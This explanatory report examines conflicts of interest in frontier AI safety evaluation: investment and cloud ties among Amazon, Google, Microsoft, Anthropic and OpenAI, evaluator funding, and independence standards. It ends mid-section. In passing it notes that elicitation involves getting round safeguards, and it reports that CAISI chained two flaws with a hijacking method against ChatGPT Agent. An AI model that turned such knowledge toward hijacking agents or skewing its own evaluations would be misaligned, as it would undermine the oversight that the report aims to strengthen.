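# Conflicts of interest in AI safety evaluation: the overlapping roles of developers, cloud providers and government evaluators

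## The companies, the evaluators and what independence means

AI safety evaluation is the testing of artificial-intelligence models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, run most of these tests themselves. Since 2023 a few outside bodies have also run some, often before a model's public release (pre-deployment evaluation). The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the American nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

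An evaluator is any organization that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims, and a third-party evaluator is one that is not part of the developer. Third parties are useful because a company selling a model has a reason to judge it favorably. But they need access to the model from the company, among other things, and the companies own shares in one another, supply one another and write standards together. Whether any of these organizations is independent depends on what each one does and how independence is defined.

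### Who does what

An organisation in this field can hold up to seven roles. It can develop models, supply cloud computing (renting out the data-centre machines that train and run models), invest in another developer, set standards (including test methods that others adopt), undergo evaluation, carry out evaluation, or buy models and computing.

Among the large AI companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing. Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly customers of such companies. They rent the machines and sell the use of the models that run on them.

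| | Develops models | Sells cloud computing | Owns part of another developer | Helps set standards or test methods | Undergoes outside evaluation | Evaluates models | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | no | no | yes | yes | its own | rents computing |
| OpenAI | yes | no | no | yes | yes | its own | rents computing |
| Google, with DeepMind | yes | yes | yes (Anthropic) | yes | yes | its own | mostly supplies itself |
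| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes (OpenAI) | yes | yes | its own | uses OpenAI's models |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes (Anthropic) | yes | yes | its own | uses Anthropic's models |
| UK AISI | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | its government buys AI |
| CAISI | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | its government buys AI |
| METR | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | uses models, many free of charge |

Evaluators treat Microsoft and Amazon as developers, although both are better known for selling other companies' models than for their own. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes May 2026 agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

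The evaluators also have overlapping roles. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reported that CAISI works with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, on ways to assess AI tools that agencies might adopt. According to its *Careers* page, METR has contributed to standards for evaluation methods and helped propose the safety policies that most major developers now have.

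An organisation with two roles has a conflict of interest when one role gives it a stake in the result of a test, or power over whoever runs the test. Other combinations of roles create no conflict. Microsoft, for example, can rent storage to a bank and train a language model without either activity affecting the other.

### What a safety evaluation is, and is not

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four methods that the institute uses. In an automated evaluation, the model answers questions in a subject such as chemistry, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. In an agent evaluation, the testers give the model software tools and a task of many steps. In one common format, they hide a "flag" in a target computer system and score the model on whether it finds it. In expert red teaming, specialists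 try to get dangerous help out of the model. In a human uplift study, the testers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take days, but a full round with red teaming can take several weeks, which is a lot to fit in before a launch date.

None of this amounts to an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a private auditing industry, set out a usable vocabulary. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, for instance how much computing went into training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic kind of assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to assure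 others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The frontier audits they propose would also require deep access to non-public information, and would look at how the company makes its safety decisions as well as at the model. (Several of the many co-authors work at METR or at Apollo Research, another evaluator, so the paper is partly a profession describing its own future.)

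Certifiers go further by declaring that a product or company meets a standard, and others then rely on the declaration without repeating the work. The AI Security Institute thinks the science is not yet mature enough to certify systems, at least as "safe".

After METR's staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people mistook the work for an audit, and METR put out a correction. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to release. It would still have been true to say that outside experts tested GPT-4 before launch, even though they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question) and never had the version that OpenAI eventually released.

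Evaluations also leave a great deal to judgement, and the judgement enters at several points.

UK AISI's staff found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one area is not evidence that the model is harmless in another. Whoever chooses the tests can therefore affect the result, because an evaluator who tests only the areas where a model is weak will report that the model is weak overall.

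Someone also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, fine-tuning, getting round the safeguards and building software tools around the model. More elicitation tends to produce higher scores. UK AISI's staff say they have a long way to go before they could claim to reach the ceiling that a motivated attacker would. A low score therefore always reflects both the model and the effort, and an evaluator who stops early can report a lower score without falsifying anything. If testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, however, the model will look more capable than it is.

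The next step is interpreting the results. The institute aims in the long term to define in advance which results would count as crossing a line. Where that has not happened, people decide whether a result is alarming after they have seen it, and perhaps after they have seen the release schedule. The last step is wording the findings. The same evaluation may be reported as "We found no evidence that the model can do this" or as "we could not rule it out in the nine days we had."

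Conflicts of interest therefore deserve more attention here than in a simple measurement such as weighing a lorry. An evaluator under improper influence could change the result through a slight bias at each of these points, without fabricating anything, and outsiders would have little evidence of it.

### The three evaluators

The British government announced UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not designate any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. It tests what companies agree to let it test. Unlike private evaluators, it can use secret intelligence when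 it judges risks to national security.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), but its agreements with the companies date from its time as CAISI, and that remains the familiar abbreviation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's by the agency's count and closer to a sixth according to the news site Transformer. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models the public has never used. Nobody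 in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to heed its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it in July 2026.

METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate charity in December 2023. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has no public powers, so it can see inside a company only with the company's agreement. Donations fund its work, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts a good deal of free model usage from them. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR has committed to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

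### Conflict, dependence, bias and capture

Writers on this subject often run four different complaints together, and the differences matter because each needs its own evidence.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an evaluator's other interest could improperly influence its judgement, whether or not it does. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states that a conflict, or the appearance of one, does not imply wrongdoing by anyone. Lawyers and ethics offices commonly divide conflicts into three kinds. An actual conflict bears on work the person is doing now, as when a tester owns shares in the company whose model she is testing. A potential conflict would bear on work the person may do later, as when she owns the shares but is testing a rival's model this month. Strictly, this example could also involve an actual conflict, because a bad result for the rival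 might help her shares. An apparent conflict is one that outsiders would reasonably suspect although it does not exist, as when she sold the shares last year but an old public register still lists them.

Some institutions treat an apparent conflict of interest as an actual one. Dartmouth's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, for example, defines a conflict by what might reasonably lead an independent observer to question someone's decisions. This approach has some merit when the whole purpose of an evaluation is to give other people confidence.

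Dependence is the evaluator's need for something that the evaluated party can withhold, such as money, access, computing or future work. It usually creates a conflict of interest, because the evaluator wants the supply to continue, but either can exist without the other. The tester who owns shares in the company has a conflict without depending on it, while an evaluator with no financial interest may still be unable to work if the company closes its account. Brundage and colleagues describe a particular difficulty in AI testing. A company's statements about its own systems may rest on full access but lack credibility, while outsiders who may be more credible often lack the access they need to judge the risk. An outsider who gets that access by asking the company for it becomes dependent on the company.

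Bias is an actual lean in judgement, and it can exist without a conflict of interest. The accounting profession's list of biases includes anchoring on the first figure one hears, looking for confirmation and groupthink, and an evaluator with no financial conflicts can suffer from all of them. Nor does dependence guarantee bias. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research-and-development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought that a staff survey on which Anthropic relied was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR published this even though it uses Anthropic's models free of charge and needs the company's cooperation. One critical review cannot settle much, since nobody knows what METR would have written about a company from which it needed nothing, but it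 does show that one cannot infer bias from a list of dependences alone.

Regulatory capture is the gradual process by which a body that should serve the public comes to serve the industry it oversees, through the exchange of staff, reliance on the industry's information, lobbying or habit. Strictly, only a regulator can be captured, and none of the three evaluators regulates anything, but the concern still applies in a looser sense. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that some critics feared CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry, after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. A single friendly report or former employee would not be enough to show capture, which would require evidence of a pattern across years of decisions.

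### What accountants and inspectors require

Older professions have had to turn these ideas into rules. Accounting has the most developed set, and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains an international code of ethics. The code sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity into five categories, all of which apply to AI testing with little adjustment.

A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence judgement. An evaluator may, for example, care more about seeing the next model than about a fee. A self-review threat arises when someone must rely on their own or a colleague's earlier judgement or work and may fail to examine it properly. UK AISI faces a mild form of this threat by design, because its staff want both to verify companies' claims and to be a "constructive partner" who helps to improve safeguards.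 A tester who suggests a fix may then have to test it.

An advocacy threat is the danger that an evaluator will promote a client's position until the evaluator's objectivity suffers. A government evaluator with a duty to help the national AI industry would face this threat. A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship leaves the evaluator too sympathetic to the other side or too ready to accept its work, as might happen with a tester who spent five years on the developer's own safety team. An intimidation threat is the danger that actual or perceived pressure will deter an evaluator from acting objectively. An evaluator who worries about losing access can face this threat even if the company never mentions it.

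An accountant who finds a threat must judge whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the accountant can remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work. Declining is a serious option in accounting because another firm can usually take the work. Only a handful of bodies can test a frontier model, so if an evaluator declines, the model may get no outside test.

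Accountants who audit must also be independent in two senses. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. Under the code, this hypothetical third party weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or could be expected to know. Outsiders seldom have all these facts about AI evaluations. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A reader who does not know the terms can't apply the test and has to decide without it whether to trust the evaluator.

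Engineering inspection takes a more structural approach to independence. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for bodies that inspect products, installations, processes and services, used to have three grades of independence. Type A was a true third party, Type B was an in-house unit that inspected only for its parent organisation, and Type C was a unit of a company in the trade that also inspected for others. In March 2026, the International Organization for Standardization replaced these with two grades, Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). Accredited bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* page.

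CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) explains that the new edition requires every inspection body to be impartial but allows different degrees of independence. The definition of inspection now explicitly combines measurement with professional judgement, which brings it closer to what AI evaluators do. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison from Australia's accreditation body, impartiality requires an inspection body to resist commercial and financial pressure, continually monitor its own relationships and those of its staff, and avoid paying anyone in a way that influences results.

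Under Type A, the body and its staff also may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. The body may not be part of a legal entity that does, or be linked to one through common owners, shared board members, a shared chain of command or a contract in a way that would let that entity influence the outcome. A body that fails any of these conditions is Type non-A. It must separate inspection from its other activities, and the person who designed or made an item may not inspect it unless the inspection scheme allows this.

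By this standard, a developer's in-house test team could at best be Type non-A. Third-party evaluators may also fall short of Type A. CAISI and UK AISI belong to governments that buy and use AI models, so their grade might depend on whether the "legal entity" is the agency, the department or the whole state. METR uses the companies' models in its own research and engineering. Read literally, that is "use" of the item inspected, but the rule was written with boilers and lifts in mind and probably wasn't meant for a product that most offices now use.

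### Three invented cases

Suppose that Anna tests models at a nonprofit evaluator. She used to work for the developer whose new model she is now testing, and she kept shares worth a year's salary. This is an actual conflict and a self-interest threat, and perhaps a familiarity threat as well. It involves no dependence, because she would still own the shares if her employer lost the company's goodwill. Nobody can tell from the shares whether she is biased. As a shareholder, she has good reason to want the company to learn of a dangerous flaw and fix it quietly, but also a reason to prefer that the public not read about it. So the shares are more likely to affect what she publishes than what she finds. The remedy is simple, since she can sell the shares or a colleague can take over the testing.

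Ben's organisation holds no shares in the developer, takes no fees from it and employs none of its former staff, but its contract forbids it to publish anything about the model without the developer's written permission. Such terms exist. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had earlier arrangements requiring it to submit certain reports to companies for review and approval. Ben's contract alone makes him dependent on the developer, and there is also an intimidation threat if he softens a sentence to get it approved. Even if he softens nothing and writes ten honest reports, the public record is skewed if the developer approves only the six mild ones, although Ben has kept his independence of mind.

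The borrowed rules handle this case badly. The threats IESBA lists concern the judgement of the person who does the work, and Ben's judgement is fine. ISO/IEC 17020 requires the inspection body to keep information from an inspection confidential unless the client discloses it or agrees to its release, or the law compels release. A Type A body could therefore go for years without publishing anything. This confidentiality makes sense when the reader of the report is the factory owner or a safety authority, but much less sense when the evaluator's purpose is to inform everybody else. For AI testing, control over publication has to count as a defect of independence in its own right.

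Chloe has neither problem, but her case involves self-review. Two years ago, unpaid, she helped the developer draft its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Her organisation is now reviewing the company's safety work. The seriousness of the conflict depends on what she has to assess. Her authorship does limited harm if she is checking whether the company followed the framework, and it helps somewhat because she knows what the clauses were for. If she has to say whether the framework is strict enough, she is judging her own work. Handing the job to a colleague would satisfy the ISO rule for Type non-A bodies, which concerns the same person doing both things. It would not remove the threat under the accountants' code, which also covers reviewing a colleague's earlier judgement.

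## Cloud and investment ties among AI developers

Anna, the invented tester with shares in the company whose model she was testing, could sell them. Several of the largest technology companies have the same kind of interest, but their holdings are so large that selling would be much harder. At the price Anthropic set for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Amazon's shares in it were worth about $161 billion. Amazon also rents computers to Anthropic, sells its Claude models to businesses and builds models that compete with Claude.

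These holdings affect who loses money when an evaluator reports a problem, and some of those who lose money also supply things that evaluators need. The holdings do not by themselves give an evaluator a conflict of interest.

### The deals behind OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. When OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI has since raised more money, which will have lowered that percentage unless Microsoft also bought more. As part of the October deal, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

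Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement in April 2026. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, though they still normally ship first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, so Microsoft gains from OpenAI's growth through revenue as well as its shares. Amazon is now an OpenAI investor too. It pledged up to $50 billion in February 2026, heise reports, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), will be the exclusive cloud for the platform on which OpenAI's business customers run AI agents.

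Anthropic's ties are better documented, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus. The final version puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion of shares that Google bought alongside the listing. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Because these prices are far below the $83 offer price, the notes already expose Amazon to Anthropic's share price almost as fully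 as shares would.

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, in November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure services. Both companies also bought shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Nvidia and Google took $10 billion each, and Microsoft shared the rest with the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

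Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than these investors have paid in. The final prospectus commits it to spending at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". The October version of the filing put the Microsoft commitment at $44.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Nvidia benefits less directly, because Anthropic rents machines containing Nvidia's chips from other companies. These companies include smaller cloud providers, with which Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic also rents from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns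 of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, these sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated from the 2025 accounts that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Nvidia has no comparable reseller role.

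Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". But Anthropic was warning about risks to its own commercial interests, from conflicts over prices and access to chips.

### How the money goes round

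Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic is the clearest example of money moving in both directions between a cloud provider and an AI developer. Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to Amazon. If both companies fulfill these terms in full, Amazon will receive at least four times as much in AWS spending as it invests.

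Anthropic then uses the rented machines to build and run Claude, and sells some access to it through Amazon, which keeps a fee. As sales grow, new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google's April investment valued the company at $350 billion. The valuation was $965 billion by June and about $1.5 trillion at the November offer price.

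Each rise in an AI developer's valuation lets its earlier investors record a gain without selling anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holding after a funding round. The same rise in value appears as a loss in Anthropic's accounts, because the notes it owes become more expensive to honour. A higher valuation also lets Anthropic raise money by selling a smaller share of the company, and it can then contract for more computing power.

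Critics call these "circular deals". So far, the label describes the spending commitments better than the actual spending. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had returned little of its investors' money to them as payment for computing. It took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing. But since the end of 2025 it has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure, which it can pay only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

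A cloud company can gain or lose from a safety finding about a model it did not build. If an evaluator reports a serious fault and Anthropic holds the model back, the cloud company that offers the model to customers loses fees on the lost sales, and its shares in Anthropic may fall in value. The rent Anthropic pays for computing power is safer, because Anthropic owes a minimum amount whether or not it has a new model to run, although that helps little if Anthropic cannot pay. The International Monetary Fund fears that all of these losses could come at once if AI earns less than expected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

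A favourable finding has the opposite effect, since a bank that was nervous about Claude may buy it after a respected evaluator reports nothing alarming. Investors do not always want bad findings suppressed, because a fault usually costs less if it is found in testing than if a customer or a criminal finds it. An investor who expects to hold the shares for ten years has good reason to want thorough tests, but less reason to want the results published in the week of a launch.

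### Following Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models Anthropic was selling when it went public. Suppose an evaluator had tested it before release and advised a three-month delay and, for simplicity, that the November 2026 shareholdings already applied.

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, partly with investors' money, and sells its models both directly and through the three big clouds. A three-month delay in releasing a model is expensive. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter.

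If the delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales, the three cloud providers would together lose about $70 million in fees, because about $440 million of those sales would have gone through them at a fee of 16 cents on the dollar. Amazon and Google together own about 3.7 billion Anthropic shares, so a two-cent fall in the share price would cost them about the same amount.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If investors read the delay as a sign of slower growth and the shares fell by a hypothetical 5 per cent, Amazon would lose about $9.4 billion and Google about $8.6 billion on paper. Amazon's loss would be closer to $17 billion if its notes were counted as shares. The share price might barely move, but on almost any assumption the shareholding matters far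 more to Amazon and Google than the resale fees do, although people who worry about cloud providers as resellers tend to look at the fees.

| Party | What it would lose by a delay | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, its founders and staff | Sales, and the value of their shares | Time to repair a fault that could cost more later |
| Amazon | Share value and resale fees | Sales of its own Nova models; value of its OpenAI investment |
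| Google | Share value and resale fees | Sales of its own Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Resale fees, and value of a smaller holding | Value of its much larger holding in OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Share value, and perhaps later chip orders | Orders from Claude's competitors |
| Broadcom | Share value; it also guarantees debt that pays for Anthropic's chips | Orders from Claude's competitors |
| AMD, Micron and TSMC | Share value, and perhaps later orders | Orders from Claude's competitors |
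| SpaceXAI | Little, while Anthropic keeps paying its rent | Sales of its own Grok models |
| Public shareholders | Share value | Protection from a larger fall after an accident |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's market value at $2.79 trillion, so a loss of $9.4 billion would be about a third of one per cent of it. Such a loss would matter to Amazon's investment team but would hardly threaten the company. A delay is much more serious for Anthropic, which has no other line of business to fall back on.

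Amazon and Google also cannot vote for an early launch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that their shares carry no votes except where the law requires it. A company organised by the co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board.

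The investors have commercial leverage. The prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Google has also promised $20 billion more, but only if Anthropic meets performance targets, and a late model could make those harder to reach, depending on what the targets are. The existence of this leverage is not evidence that anyone has used it to hurry a release.

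### What the competition authorities found

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships more closely than other public bodies have. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

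The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and, in some cases, rights to revenue. They also had varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff thought that this could affect other firms' access to computing and engineers, make it costly for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The report was a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, said in November 2026 that the Anthropic holdings create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

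The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first had to decide whether each partnership counted as a merger that it had the power to investigate. It decided that none of the three did, so it never ruled on whether they harm competition. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and its overlap with Amazon too slight. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control of OpenAI's commercial policy.

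The deals in these decisions have all grown since. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic when the CMA ruled and has now invested about $18 billion. The turnover argument would be much harder to make with Anthropic's current revenue, but the lack of votes would still count against a finding of influence.

Both authorities examined competition and did not consider whether a cloud company's stake affects safety testing, so a decision not to investigate a merger is not evidence either way on that question. The FTC staff's point about information is also relevant to safety evaluation. A host's access to a developer's technical secrets is a concern for competition, but it may also give the host knowledge about the model that a third-party evaluator would want.

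### The cloud company as gatekeeper

A cloud provider that hosts a model can act as a separate safety check. It can test the model before listing it, set conditions in its contracts with developers and customers, and take the model down.

When Microsoft added the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said that the model had undergone red teaming, automated assessments of its behaviour and security reviews. That is useful, but it is a company's description of its own tests on a product it was about to sell. Government testing does not necessarily provide an independent check. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft's announcement of its agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, describes testing Microsoft's own frontier models but does not mention testing the other developers' models that Microsoft resells.

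Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The trials were small and caused no known harm, but Microsoft skipped the review while it was OpenAI's largest backer and had a commercial interest in improving Bing.

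Contracts can also give a host a way to refuse a model. The April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI's products launch elsewhere first if Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need. In the published summary, that clause covers technical support, and there is no equivalent for a model that Microsoft considers unsafe, though the full contract may say more.

A cloud provider's strongest formal power over a model is to stop offering it. This can protect the provider's own customers and reputation, but one provider acting alone can't keep a model off the market. Claude is available on three clouds, so a customer who can no longer buy it from Microsoft can buy it from Amazon or directly from Anthropic, which makes more than half of its sales without the clouds.

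A cloud provider also has the most reason to avoid rejecting or criticizing the model in which it has invested most, which may be the model it knows best. Microsoft could have refused DeepSeek's model and lost little beyond some business, whereas Amazon would put billions of dollars of its Anthropic shares at risk by publicly declaring Claude unsafe.

### Whether rivals would expose the faults

A good reply to much of this is that Anthropic's investors are also its competitors, and no single company controls every route to the customer. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Google wants to sell more Gemini, and SpaceXAI does not appear in the list of Anthropic's main backers, so each may have less reason to hide a dangerous flaw in Claude. Hiding a flaw from all of them would be harder than hiding it from one loyal owner. Interests also differ within large companies. At Google, the people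 who sell Gemini and the people who manage its investments may want quite different things from a report on Claude.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, including faults. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and competitors normally get no access before release, when a warning would be most useful. If a competitor does publish damaging findings, readers also have reason to question its motives. Testing by two companies with opposing interests is better than testing by one, but someone else still has to judge between them.

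Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk suggests a further limit on evaluation by rivals. A rival has a clear motive to show that Claude is worse than its own model at refusing a particular request, but much less motive to show that Claude has a dangerous ability that its own model probably shares. Pre-deployment evaluation exists to produce findings of the second kind.

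Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither would gain much by starting a public dispute about which developer is less safe.

### The machines and datasets that evaluators use

Evaluators need computers as well, especially for agent evaluations, which they may run many times over to get a reliable score. The obvious places to rent such machines are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which own shares in Anthropic. (Amazon also gives cloud credits to UK AISI's research fund.)

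Evaluators depend less on any one cloud provider than on the developer that gives them access to a model. An evaluator that falls out with Amazon can move its tests to another cloud, though this takes time, while only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Claude model. An evaluator of Claude that moved from Amazon to Google would still be renting from an Anthropic shareholder. Some evaluators can use public computing instead. The British government promised its institute priority access to a publicly funded network of supercomputers, but a nonprofit such as METR has no guarantee of such access.

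Evaluators also rely on shared libraries of models and test questions, the best known of which is the website Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep it open. Nvidia makes its own models, supplies chips to most of the industry and now holds shares in Anthropic, so the library's owner would have an interest in the performance of many of the models it hosts.

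The danger is limited for open datasets, because anyone can copy one and keep using the copy. It is greater for test sets that are available only on request, a restriction meant to stop developers from training on the answers. Evaluators would be relying on a company with a stake in the results to keep those questions private, and to keep hosting tests on which its own models, or those of its customers, do badly.

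## Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators also have to pay their staff, who could often earn more by building frontier models than by testing them. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it had to compete directly with developers for staff while developers' pay was "skyrocketing".

Governments, donors and the companies under test can all support evaluators. A company may pay a fee or let the evaluator use its models for free. METR relies on government funding, donations and free model access, but not on fees.

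| Way of paying | What the payer can withhold | Main threat to independence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Next year's budget, and senior officials' jobs | Pressure from ministers who want good news about AI (advocacy, intimidation) | UK AISI, CAISI |
| Philanthropy | The next grant | Reluctance to disappoint a donor, or to harm a company in which the donor owns shares (self-interest) | METR |
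| Fees from the evaluated company | The next contract | Reluctance to lose a customer (self-interest, intimidation) | Apollo Research |
| Payment in kind | Free model use, computing and credits | As for fees, but harder for outsiders to see because there may be no invoice | METR |

### Public budgets

The British government gave UK AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That averages almost $12 million a month, more than CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, though donors may pay the money out over several years.

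No developer can cut either agency's budget, so Anthropic cannot cut the salary of a UK AISI tester who reports a serious fault in Claude. Ministers can cut UK AISI's budget, and they may have their own reasons to want good news about AI. The Bloomberg columnist wrote that UK AISI "lacks commercial conflicts of interest", which is fair for its testing budget.

Both agencies are publicly funded, but they test under voluntary agreements and have no right to see a model. CAISI has done useful work with very little money. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. They combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. UK AISI has several times as much money, yet it could not verify the final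 safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to take OpenAI's word that they worked.

### The Alignment Project

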